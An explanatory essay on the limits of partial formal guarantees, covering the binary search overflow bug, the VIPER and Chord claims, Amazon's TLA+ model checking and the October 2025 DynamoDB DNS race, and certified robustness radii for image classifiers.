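# When partial formal guarantees are worth having and when they mislead

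## What a formal guarantee says and where it stops

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish how a computer system behaves. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and then either proves that the system meets it or has a program check every possible case. The resulting proof or exhaustive check is a formal guarantee that the system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Some compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and microprocessors have such guarantees, and AI agents now write some of the proofs.

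Every formal guarantee is partial because it covers only some properties, inputs, components and versions of a system. A proof that rules out one kind of fault can still be well worth having when ten other kinds remain. Problems arise when someone mistakes it for a broader guarantee and drops a precaution that the proof does not replace.

Written out, a formal guarantee has this form:

*For every input in a set X, under assumptions A, the formal model M satisfies property P.*

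A proof is a deduction about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system, rather than about the running system itself. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what security proofs deliver to users, emphasizes this difference. A claim that a deployed system is secure concerns the physical world, and only observation can support it. So a successful attack on the real machine never refutes a sound proof, but shows that the model or the proof's assumptions did not match the machine.

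Unlike a proof, a test runs the actual program on the actual processor, with no formal model in between, but it covers only the inputs someone tried. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly six centuries. A proof covers all of them at once. Murray and van Oorschot point out that even fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, gives assurance only if the deployed program never reaches a state the fuzzer missed. They think there is almost no chance of that condition holding for any non-trivial program. It is much harder to judge whether the assumptions behind a given proof will hold.

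### A valid proof and a failing program

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the value could be. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and computes a midpoint, mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down. It compares the item there with the target value and discards the half that cannot contain the target.

The proof of correctness rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. Here, the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between low and high. Each comparison preserves the invariant because the list is sorted. As long as low ≤ high, the midpoint satisfies low ≤ mid ≤ high, so every round checks a real position in the list and eliminates at least that one. The range from low to high therefore keeps shrinking, and the program must stop, either having found the value or having established that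 it is absent.

This argument is valid. Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), and tested it too. *Extra, Extra* (2006), by the Google engineer Joshua Bloch, reported a bug in Bentley's program. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug, which had been there for about nine years when it broke someone's program. To find the midpoint, the program adds low and high, the ends of the range it is searching, and halves the sum. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum should be 2.5 billion, but the machine wraps it round to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, so the program tries to read the item at a negative position. Java halts with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable. The bug only appears in lists of roughly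 a billion items or more, a size that Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s and common at Google by 2006.

The proof relied on the fact that the average of two numbers lies between them, which holds for unbounded integers but fails when a 32-bit sum overflows. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, classifies the mistake as a wrong property but notes that it could also be a broken assumption (no overflow). It could equally count as an unfaithful formal model. Under any of these classifications, the theorem is still true, but it describes a program with unbounded integers, which nobody runs.

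A programmer can fix the code by computing low + (high − low) / 2, whose intermediate values never exceed high. Alternatively, the person doing the proof can correct the formal model. The documentation of SBV, a programming library that sends such questions to an automatic solver, declares the two positions as 32-bit integers, and the solver reports the overflow in the addition. Bloch concluded that a program still needs testing after it has been proved correct. His own fix for C had to be corrected in 2008 because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

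### Ways of being partial

A proved property may be narrower than its name suggests. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc", short for increment, whose only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer. A version that subtracts one meets this specification. A more realistic example is "leftpad", a small routine that pads text to a given width. Several people proved that its output has the right number of characters, but users want text that lines up on the screen, and some Unicode characters take up no width of their own. According to the newsletter, this gap exists partly because the stronger property is hard to prove and partly because nobody knows how to write down "people will see this as aligned".

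At the extreme, a theorem can be vacuous, true only because its assumptions can never all hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, notes that such a theorem passes the proof checker but establishes nothing. Gaps in specifications are not rare. Ji (2024), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, altered verified code in small ways, looked for variants that still met the specification, and used the projects' test suites to judge whether each gap was deliberate. The method helped confirm 13 blind spots in one open-source codebase and 21 in another. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports that some specification mistakes had survived for years.

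Limits on inputs are easier to see if someone states them. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to a software library. The resulting proof covers exactly the calls the harness makes, and other programs might use the library differently. The proof also has a 64 MB bound, and raising it requires regenerating the specification and repeating the proof.

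A mismatch between the formal model and the machine can stay hidden for much longer. In formal models of computers, a memory cell usually changes only when the program writes to it. But in a row-hammer attack, rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, exploits speculative execution, in which processors run ahead of a program's safety checks and leave traces in the cache, the fast memory beside the processor. Murray and van Oorschot observe that one could have proved, in a reasonable formal model, that a guarded read from an array touches only certain parts of the cache, even though this is untrue on many modern processors. Adding speculative execution to the model would repair that proof, but future processors might behave in other ways the model leaves out.

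A proof also depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the running system. This includes the compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. One server, for instance, treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived. The bugs clustered along the verification boundary, between the parts of a system that the proofs cover and the parts they do not.

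The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. It must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. In July 2026 the proof assistant Lean was found to be unsound. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Ramana Kumar had used the flaw, with AI assistance, to produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, according to the postmortem excerpted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

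DeMillo and Lipton, critics of program verification since the 1970s, take the episode as proof in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that machine checking only hides the human trust beneath it. They add that the independent checker nanoda missed the error because it shared Lean's blind spots. According to Lean's release note, however, nanoda did not have the same bug, and Kumar got past it by exploiting a second, unrelated one. This suggests that independent checkers are more useful than DeMillo and Lipton allow, though someone who sets out to fool them can still succeed. In October 2025, Computer Things ranked prover bugs as far rarer than every other way for verified code to go wrong, but AI tools have since found a series of them in Lean. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also reports bugs that let verifiers accept false claims about ordinary code, even when no one is trying to fool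 them.

A formal guarantee can also stop holding over time. A proof applies to one version of the code, and Murray and van Oorschot warn that changing a single line can invalidate large amounts of formal reasoning. Even if the code stays the same, a supplier may change a service it depends on.

Finally, some guarantees carry a stated chance of error. A method that judges a system from random samples may yield a conclusion that is wrong with probability at most 0.001, since the sample could be unrepresentative. That bound covers only sampling error. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability that a proof's assumptions hold in reality, but Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can do so without large amounts of data.

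### Four families of partial guarantee

Bounded verification checks every behaviour up to a fixed limit, such as a number of processes, steps or loop iterations. It will find any violation within that limit but proves nothing about behaviour beyond it.

A certified radius is a distance around one input within which a classifier's answer provably does not change. For a photograph, altering the pixels by less than the radius cannot change the label, though a larger alteration might. The guarantee does not cover whether the original label was correct.

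Typed interfaces rely on type safety, the guarantee that a program that passes the type checker cannot have certain kinds of errors when it runs. The types specify the form of the data passed between components, but usually not its meaning.

A sandbox is meant to stop a program from reading or changing anything outside the memory and services its host gave it. Sandbox proofs cover only this isolation, and the program may do anything inside the sandbox.

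### When a partial guarantee pays

There is good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that the random testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two standard compilers that translate C code into machine instructions. Csmith found none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Most of the CompCert bugs that *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) discusses were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions and which the proof doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues likewise found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves after searching for more than eight months.

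A guarantee that reduces bugs in one part of a system may not make the whole system safer, because people may respond by testing less or skipping a review. A simple calculation shows how much of this can happen before it cancels the guarantee's benefit.

Set the total risk before the guarantee at 1. The guarantee removes a share s and leaves 1 − s. Then people relax other safeguards, and the remaining risk grows by a fraction g. The new total is (1 − s)(1 + g), and the guarantee still pays when

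(1 − s)(1 + g) < 1, that is, when g < s / (1 − s).

A little complacency can cancel the benefit of a narrow guarantee. If a guarantee removes a fifth of the risk (s = 0.2), the threshold is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the remaining risk then grows by 10 percent, the total falls to 0.88 of its original level and the proof was worth having. If it grows by 40 percent, the total rises to 1.12 and everyone would have been safer without the proof. With s = 0.7, the threshold is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, so the remaining risk could more than triple before the benefit was gone.

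The calculation treats risks as separate amounts that add up. But an attacker who finds one route closed may try another, and then the true s is smaller than the share of past incidents would suggest. The calculation also omits the drawbacks of verification, which go beyond the labour of proving. Murray and van Oorschot describe changes that engineers make to a system so that a proof will go through. For one analysis of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections, researchers added a message to make the protocol easier to analyse, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that message stopped any real attack. Some such changes may even introduce weaknesses that the proof cannot detect.

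The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone knows s or g. Murray and van Oorschot had no method for measuring how many real attacks a proof's side effects stop, or how much of the proof's value remains when one assumption fails. Bug counts do not give s, because one bug may matter more than fifty others. The inequality can still help identify a bad trade. Someone who wants to cut testing because a proof covers a fifth of the risk should have a reason to think the remaining risk will grow by less than a quarter.

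### Uncovered failures and false assurance

A failure outside a guarantee is a failure in a part or aspect of a system that the proof didn't cover. CompCert's faulty assembly printing is an example, and it requires no mistaken belief. False assurance is confidence in a property that nobody proved, based on a proof of a narrower one, and it can exist when nothing has failed. (Ji uses the phrase for faults in the verification process itself.) An incident is enough to establish a failure outside a guarantee, but showing false assurance requires evidence that someone believed or claimed more than the proof supported.

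Lean's home page advertised a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness in mathematical proof, software and hardware verification". Even a bug-free proof checker cannot guarantee absolute correctness for hardware, because it can certify only statements about a formal model of the hardware.

Britain's Ministry of Defence developed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its designers described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the individual logic gates. Avra Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that she had proved that the second level matched the first, though the proof did not cover the chip's arithmetic. She had worked out the behaviour of the third level but had not finished comparing it with the top. To her knowledge, the gate level had been simulated but not formally verified. The top-level description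 also left out how the chip resets and how it responds to memory failure, so no proof against that description could cover either.

Promotional material for the VIPER microprocessor nevertheless offered customers "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn objected that the word "verified" must "under no circumstances be allowed to confer a false sense of security". Brock and Hunt reviewed the work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) and found insufficient evidence that the gate-level design provably implemented the specification.

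At least one customer had taken the claims seriously. A July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, which Windley (1990) forwarded to a mailing list in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reported that Teknis, an Australian company, was building a railway signalling and crossing system around VIPER. Eighteen months into that work, Teknis threatened to sue for misrepresentation. The ministry replied that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. In May 1991 a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that nobody had found an error in the design and that theoreticians were still debating whether it could be called "proved" (Hansard, 1991). Legal proceedings were under way by then, and the ministry was not using VIPER in any of its own safety-critical computer systems.

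## Model checking at Amazon and the DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used formal verification on its most critical designs since 2011. Its main tool has been the model checker, a program that checks every behaviour of a formal model up to some fixed size. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, was an early success for the method. DynamoDB still failed in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025 because of a timing error in a component that nobody had modelled, and the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours.

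### How bounded verification works

A model checker treats a system as a set of states connected by transitions. A state records everything relevant at one moment, such as the value of each variable and how far each process has got in its program. A transition is one step by one process. The engineer also supplies an invariant, which here means a condition that must hold in every reachable state.

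Suppose two processes each try to add one to a shared counter. A process reads the counter into a private copy, then writes back that copy plus one and discards it. The invariant is that the counter is 2 once both processes have finished. The checker starts with the counter at 0 and tries every transition, which gives two new states, since either process could read first. It does the same from each new state, skips any state it has already visited, and stops when it finds no more. This system has only 12 reachable states, and one of them violates the invariant because both processes have finished and the counter is 1. The checker then prints a counterexample trace, which lists the steps that lead to the bad state: the first process reads 0, the second reads 0, the first writes 1, and the second writes 1.

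Two processes with two steps each can interleave in 6 ways, and five processes with five steps each can interleave in about 620 trillion. Many of those orderings pass through the same states, which reduces how much the checker has to store, but the number of states still grows so fast that engineers usually have to cap the number of processes, messages or steps.

The result also depends on how much the formal model does in a single step. If the model lets a process read and write the counter in one indivisible step, the bad state can't occur and the checker reports no error. That result is wrong for a program that reads and writes separately, though it is correct for one that uses an indivisible processor instruction to do both.

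### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers who rely on bounded checks usually assume that most design errors show up in small instances. This assumption, called the small-scope hypothesis, is about the errors people tend to make, so the evidence for it has to come from experience.

Some protocols allow a stronger guarantee because they have a "cutoff", an instance size at which correctness implies correctness at every size. Checking the cutoff instance proves the whole protocol correct, as formally modeled. *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Bhat and Nagar, 2022) gives conditions that let an automatic solver confirm a cutoff. It identifies cutoffs for several complex protocols, many of which had no known cutoff before.

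The best field evidence is *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems. Two nodes (computers) were enough to reproduce 84 percent of the failures, and three were enough for 98 percent. Most failures needed several input events, usually no more than three, and the order nearly always mattered. Model checkers are good at finding such failures because they try every order of events.

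One failure in the sample occurred only with more than 1,024 simultaneous connections to the data store Redis, which exceeded an operating system limit. A check with three nodes would miss this failure unless the engineer included the limit in the formal model and scaled that limit down. The sample may also undercount such failures because it contains only those that developers managed to confirm.

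Even an instance with few processes can need a long trace to expose a violation. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a set of proof problems built from real system designs, includes SlateDB WAL, a write-ahead log (a record of changes that a database keeps for recovery). It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved a property claimed for the log's formal model with a trace of 58 transitions. In another design, Walgit WAL, two branches of a definition overlapped, and the model checker always took the first one that applied. Reordering the branches exposed a violation that an "exhaustive" search had missed, in which recovery lost committed data.

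### Chord, and a claim of provable correctness

Chord is a method for spreading data across many computers without a central server. The computers form a ring, and each keeps a pointer to the next one, its successor, and a short list of backup successors in case that one fails. Computers may join or fail at any time, and a maintenance protocol is supposed to repair the ring afterwards. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord listed "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features, and for several years the paper was among the most cited in computer science.

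Pamela Zave of AT&T Laboratories wrote out the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, a modelling language with an automatic checker. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) reported that no published version of Chord was correct under the designers' own assumptions about failures. Seven properties that the designers had claimed as invariants failed in the original version. The proof behind the claim covered only members joining and the ring settling down, with no failures, according to *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010). As with the VIPER chip, people had advertised a broad guarantee based on a partial one.

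One of the counterexamples needs only four computers. Members 25 and 60 form a ring, so each one's backup successor is itself. Members 31 and 19 then join, one in each gap. If both newcomers fail before the old members have refreshed their backup pointers, 25 and 60 each promote their backup and point to themselves. This leaves two rings of one member each, which the protocol cannot rejoin.

Zave could use Alloy to check networks of only five to eight members and to search traces of fewer than five steps, while a typical counterexample took about 20. She had to find the long traces by hand, working backwards from a bad state, and then used Alloy to confirm them. Such bounds weaken a finding of no errors, but a valid trace in which a four-member ring breaks disproves the general claim, however small the search was.

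Zave later repaired the protocol. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) gives an informal proof for networks of any size and, to guard against human error in that proof, an exhaustive check of networks with up to nine nodes. When she checked her draft designs, going from five nodes to six exposed many new counterexamples, and going to seven or more exposed none. This fits the small-scope hypothesis, but someone who checked only up to five nodes would have found no errors in a faulty protocol.

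It is less clear how much harm Chord's flaws did. David Wetherall, who wrote the public review printed with the 2012 paper, noted that working systems must survive worse failures than the paper considered and may have their own ways to repair a broken ring. Other critics told Zave that implementers had already fixed the obvious flaws and that the rest would almost never matter. She replied that at least some published implementations still contained them.

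### What Amazon has checked

Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon, was unhappy with the quality of several distributed systems he had worked on but believed, like most of his colleagues, that formal methods suited only tiny problems. Zave's 2012 paper changed his mind, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). He tried Alloy, found that it could not easily express the data structures he needed, and settled on TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, with its model checker TLC.

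By 2014 seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The paper tabulates six algorithms from storage, database and locking services. Checking found ten bugs across five of them, and more in proposed fixes and optimisations. One algorithm had a subtle bug that several reviews missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. After an engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, the model checker TLC found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

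The most serious example comes from DynamoDB, which keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the replication mechanism, had already tested it with simulated network faults, run long stress tests and written informal proofs, which uncovered some bugs. He then wrote a TLA+ specification and checked it with the TLC model checker on a cluster of ten servers. TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and the shortest such trace had 35 steps. Rath is convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. Nobody tested that claim, and the account comes from Amazon's own engineers, but the trace is solid evidence that the design was wrong.

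AWS later added a second language, P, because many engineers found TLA+ too much like mathematics. In P, engineers describe a design as state machines that exchange messages. Brooker and Desai recount in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that the team behind the storage service S3 used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early. Engineers working in P and TLA+ also found a way to cut a distributed commit in the Aurora database from two network round trips to one and a half. A check that covers one protocol well lets engineers make that protocol faster without guessing whether the change is safe.

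Engineers usually asked how they could know that the running code matched the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we don't". In one locking algorithm, the checker missed a liveness bug (a failure to do something the system must eventually do) because nobody had set it to check liveness. Newcombe and colleagues also knew of no feasible way to predict self-reinforcing overloads, as when a slow server causes clients to retry and the retries slow it down further.

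AWS has since worked on checking whether code follows its design. In 2023 it built PObserve, which takes logs from a running system and checks whether the recorded behaviour matches the P specification. PObserve covers the real code, but only the runs that have happened.

### The night of 19 October

DNS translates a name such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which share out incoming requests, so software updates its DNS records constantly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes two components of this software. The DNS Planner writes plans, each of which lists load balancers and their weights. The DNS Enactor applies a plan through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate data-centre zones, so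 that one can keep working if another fails.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one last applied. It then works through the endpoints, the network names that customers connect to. After finishing, it deletes plans much older than its own. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor applied one of the newest to every endpoint. Just as the second Enactor began its clean-up, the delayed one reached the main regional endpoint and, relying on a check that was by then long out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind, which removed every address for the endpoint.

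Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail at Amazon's re:Invent conference later that year, according to a machine-made transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and the delay arose because one of them failed to get the lock several times in a row. Howard also described a second defect. With every update, the software saved a pointer to the previously active plan so that operators could roll back. Once the active plan was gone, there was nothing to point to. The code could not handle an empty pointer, so no Enactor could install anything further. Without this defect, he said, the event would still have been very large, but the system would have recovered quickly.

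The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause at 12:38 am and restored the DNS records by 2:25 am. Customers could reconnect by 2:40 am, so DynamoDB itself was unreachable for just under three hours. Most of the remaining disruption came from services that had trouble recovering. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to maintain leases on its physical servers. Many leases had expired, and when DynamoDB came back, EC2 had so many to renew that the attempts timed out and were queued again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines. A backlog of network settings followed, and then load balancers took healthy machines out of service because their health checks were failing. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 pm, and AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm. Some clusters of the data-warehouse service Redshift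 stayed down until the next morning.

EC2's collapse was the kind of self-reinforcing overload that Amazon's engineers had said in 2014 was beyond what TLA+ could address. Brooker and Desai call such failures metastable, rank them among the most important causes of downtime in cloud systems, and report that AWS increasingly studies them by simulation. Model checking the DNS automation might have prevented the trigger, but it would not have changed how EC2 behaves after losing its database for three hours.

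### Reproducing the race

Within days, outsiders had reproduced the fault from Amazon's public account. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled one Planner and two Enactors in Promela, the language of the model checker Spin. He first used the invariant that DNS must stay valid even when an Enactor has replaced a newer plan with an older one. He later added the simpler rule that no process may delete the active plan. Spin found violations of both. In the failing trace, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, the slower one then activates plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Spin had stored only 23,201 states when it reported the first violation.

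*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* strips the problem down further. Its two Enactors each have three steps: take a plan, apply it, clean up. The invariant is again that the active plan must never be deleted. Suppose there are three plans and clean-up deletes anything at least two versions old. The failing trace then takes eight Enactor steps:

| Step | Enactor | Action | Active plan |
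|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | takes plan 1, then stalls | none |
| 2 | B | takes plan 2 | none |
| 3 | B | applies plan 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B | cleans up; plan 1 is too recent to delete | 2 |
| 5 | B | takes plan 3 | 2 |
| 6 | B | applies plan 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A | applies plan 1 | 1 |
| 8 | B | cleans up and deletes plan 1 | deleted |

One Enactor can't cause the problem, because it always finishes its clean-up before taking another plan. Two are enough, so this error fits the small-scope hypothesis about as well as any error can.

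A formal model could still have missed the race. The TLA+ version began as a ChatGPT translation of Younas's code that treated all of an Enactor's work as one indivisible step. The race could not occur in that version, just as the counter error could not occur when reading and writing were a single action. If an engineer had written it before the outage, the checker would have reported no error, and the engineer might have trusted the result. Zave, in *Comparisons of Alloy and Spin*, warns students about "the magic of meaningless push-button verification". Both reconstructions were also made with hindsight, as Younas acknowledges, by people who knew which steps to separate and which invariant to test. Neither includes the rollback pointer that kept the real system from repairing itself.

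### Would a formal model have helped, and did anyone think there was one?

Howard said that DynamoDB had many formal models but none for its DNS management. After the outage, his team built one in TLA+ from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but over the years the implementation had drifted from it in what Howard called "little details", which introduced the race. He concluded that a formal model at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. Lorin Hochstein argues more firmly on his blog, Surfing Complexity, that a check at design time would not have caught the race, because it did not exist yet.

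That is true of a check done once, but the DynamoDB team adds each new feature that affects its replication protocol to the specification and checks it again. Doing the same for DNS might have caught the race, if someone had noticed that the small changes mattered to the design. People often don't notice, and the maintainers of Wasmtime, which runs sandboxed programs, also let a proof fall out of date.

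Howard's team then used Amazon Q to compare the formal model with the production code. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications, such as a fixed queue of plans where the real system has an endless supply. Others led to the race. The engineers fixed the code, repeated the comparison and deployed the fix to every region by 28 October. An AI tool's comparison is useful evidence that code and design agree, but it isn't a proof, so the guarantee still doesn't cover the link between them.

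There appears to be no record that anyone at Amazon believed model checking covered the DNS automation, and no sign that engineers tested that software less because another part of DynamoDB had been checked. Howard's account suggests an oversight: "I wish we'd thought about doing a formal modeling system way back." He described the Enactors' locking scheme as a consensus algorithm in disguise, which AWS would normally model if it recognised it as one. The public evidence suggests a failure outside the guarantee rather than false assurance.

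Outsiders could more easily be misled. Amazon had written in 2022 that it used formal methods on DynamoDB's "control plane" as well as on replication, and a reader could take "control plane" to include DNS management. A week after the outage, a member of the TLA+ mailing list wrote that the failure could have been prevented because DynamoDB used TLA+, which could catch this sort of behaviour. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho answered that using TLA+ in DynamoDB "doesn't mean everything is checked with TLA+". Markus (2025), in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, then quoted Amazon's description of what it had specified, which was the core replication protocol.

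## Certified radii for image classifiers

Amazon's engineers could write down what DynamoDB's replication had to do, but nobody can do this for an image classifier, which labels pictures, because nobody can define a cat, for example, in terms of pixel values. Researchers instead prove a narrower property, that no sufficiently small change to a picture will change its label. The main theorem is sound and holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only very small changes, and a certified label can still be wrong.

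### Adversarial examples

An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate how each pixel affects the score of each label, then change every pixel slightly to raise the score of a wrong label. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label.

Researchers have proposed many defences, such as training the network on attacked pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that stronger attacks later broke most of them. Testing a defence shows only that the attacks tried have failed, whereas a certified radius rules out every attack that stays within it.

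A certified radius depends on how distance is defined. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers, as in ordinary geometry. The L∞ distance is the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. A certificate for one distance gives much weaker protection, or none worth having, against an attacker who uses another.

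### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier and build a new one that takes votes. To label and certify a picture, their program does the following:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and note which label the original classifier gives most often.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
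3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound is too high with probability at most 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network on its own.

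The proof works because moving a picture moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move can change only some of the votes. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all classifiers that give the label at least a share p of the votes, the one that would lose the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length d, this worst-case classifier still gives the label a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument assumes nothing about how the network works inside, so it applies to networks far too large to analyse. No one can improve the formula without knowing more than p, because for any move longer than σΦ⁻¹(p), some classifier with the same votes would change its answer.

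Suppose σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 numbers, each one moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. But turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the radius. So the certificate covers a faint change to the whole picture but does not rule out that one white dot would change the label. A slight rotation would normally also move the picture far outside the radius.

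More votes don't increase the radius much. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. A larger σ allows larger radii, but the noise then hides more of the image and the classifier makes more mistakes.

### Accuracy and cost

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get both the correct label and a radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0, 19 percent at 2.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. The classifier that reached 49 percent correctly labeled 67 percent of unaltered photographs, and the one that reached 12 percent correctly labeled only 44 percent. Within a year, training on pictures altered to fool the classifier raised the four certified accuracies to 56, 45, 28 and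 20 percent.

More recent results vary widely with the difficulty of the pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 on MNIST, which has small images of handwritten digits, up from 89.8 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, measured 39 percent at a radius of 0.5 for one publicly released classifier with plain smoothing. Other classifiers may do better. The same classifier scored only 24 percent on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten categories. Although each certificate is a theorem about one picture, certified accuracy is a statistic about a test set and can drop on new pictures, as ordinary accuracy does.

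Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 hours on one card. Researchers therefore tend to certify small samples. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet photographs, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250. Labelling a photograph without certifying a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, though the classifier abstained on 12 percent of photographs.

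Faster methods usually weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict how the vote would turn out, so that one calculation replaces up to 10,000, and they report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of the full method. But their guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, which need not hold for pictures an attacker chooses. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. They replace most of the noisy copies with an approximation that treats the network as linear near the picture, so their radii depend on how accurate that approximation is.

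Two other families of methods avoid random sampling. Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes these ranges from layer to layer and certifies the top label if it still has the highest score in the worst case. The ranges widen at every layer, so engineers have to train the network specially to keep them narrow, and the method becomes impractical for large networks. Lipschitz methods limit how fast any score can change as the picture changes. If changing the picture by a distance d changes each score by at most L × d, and the top score leads by m, the label holds within a distance of m/(2L). These methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of network and often give smaller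 radii.

### Radii that the proof did not support

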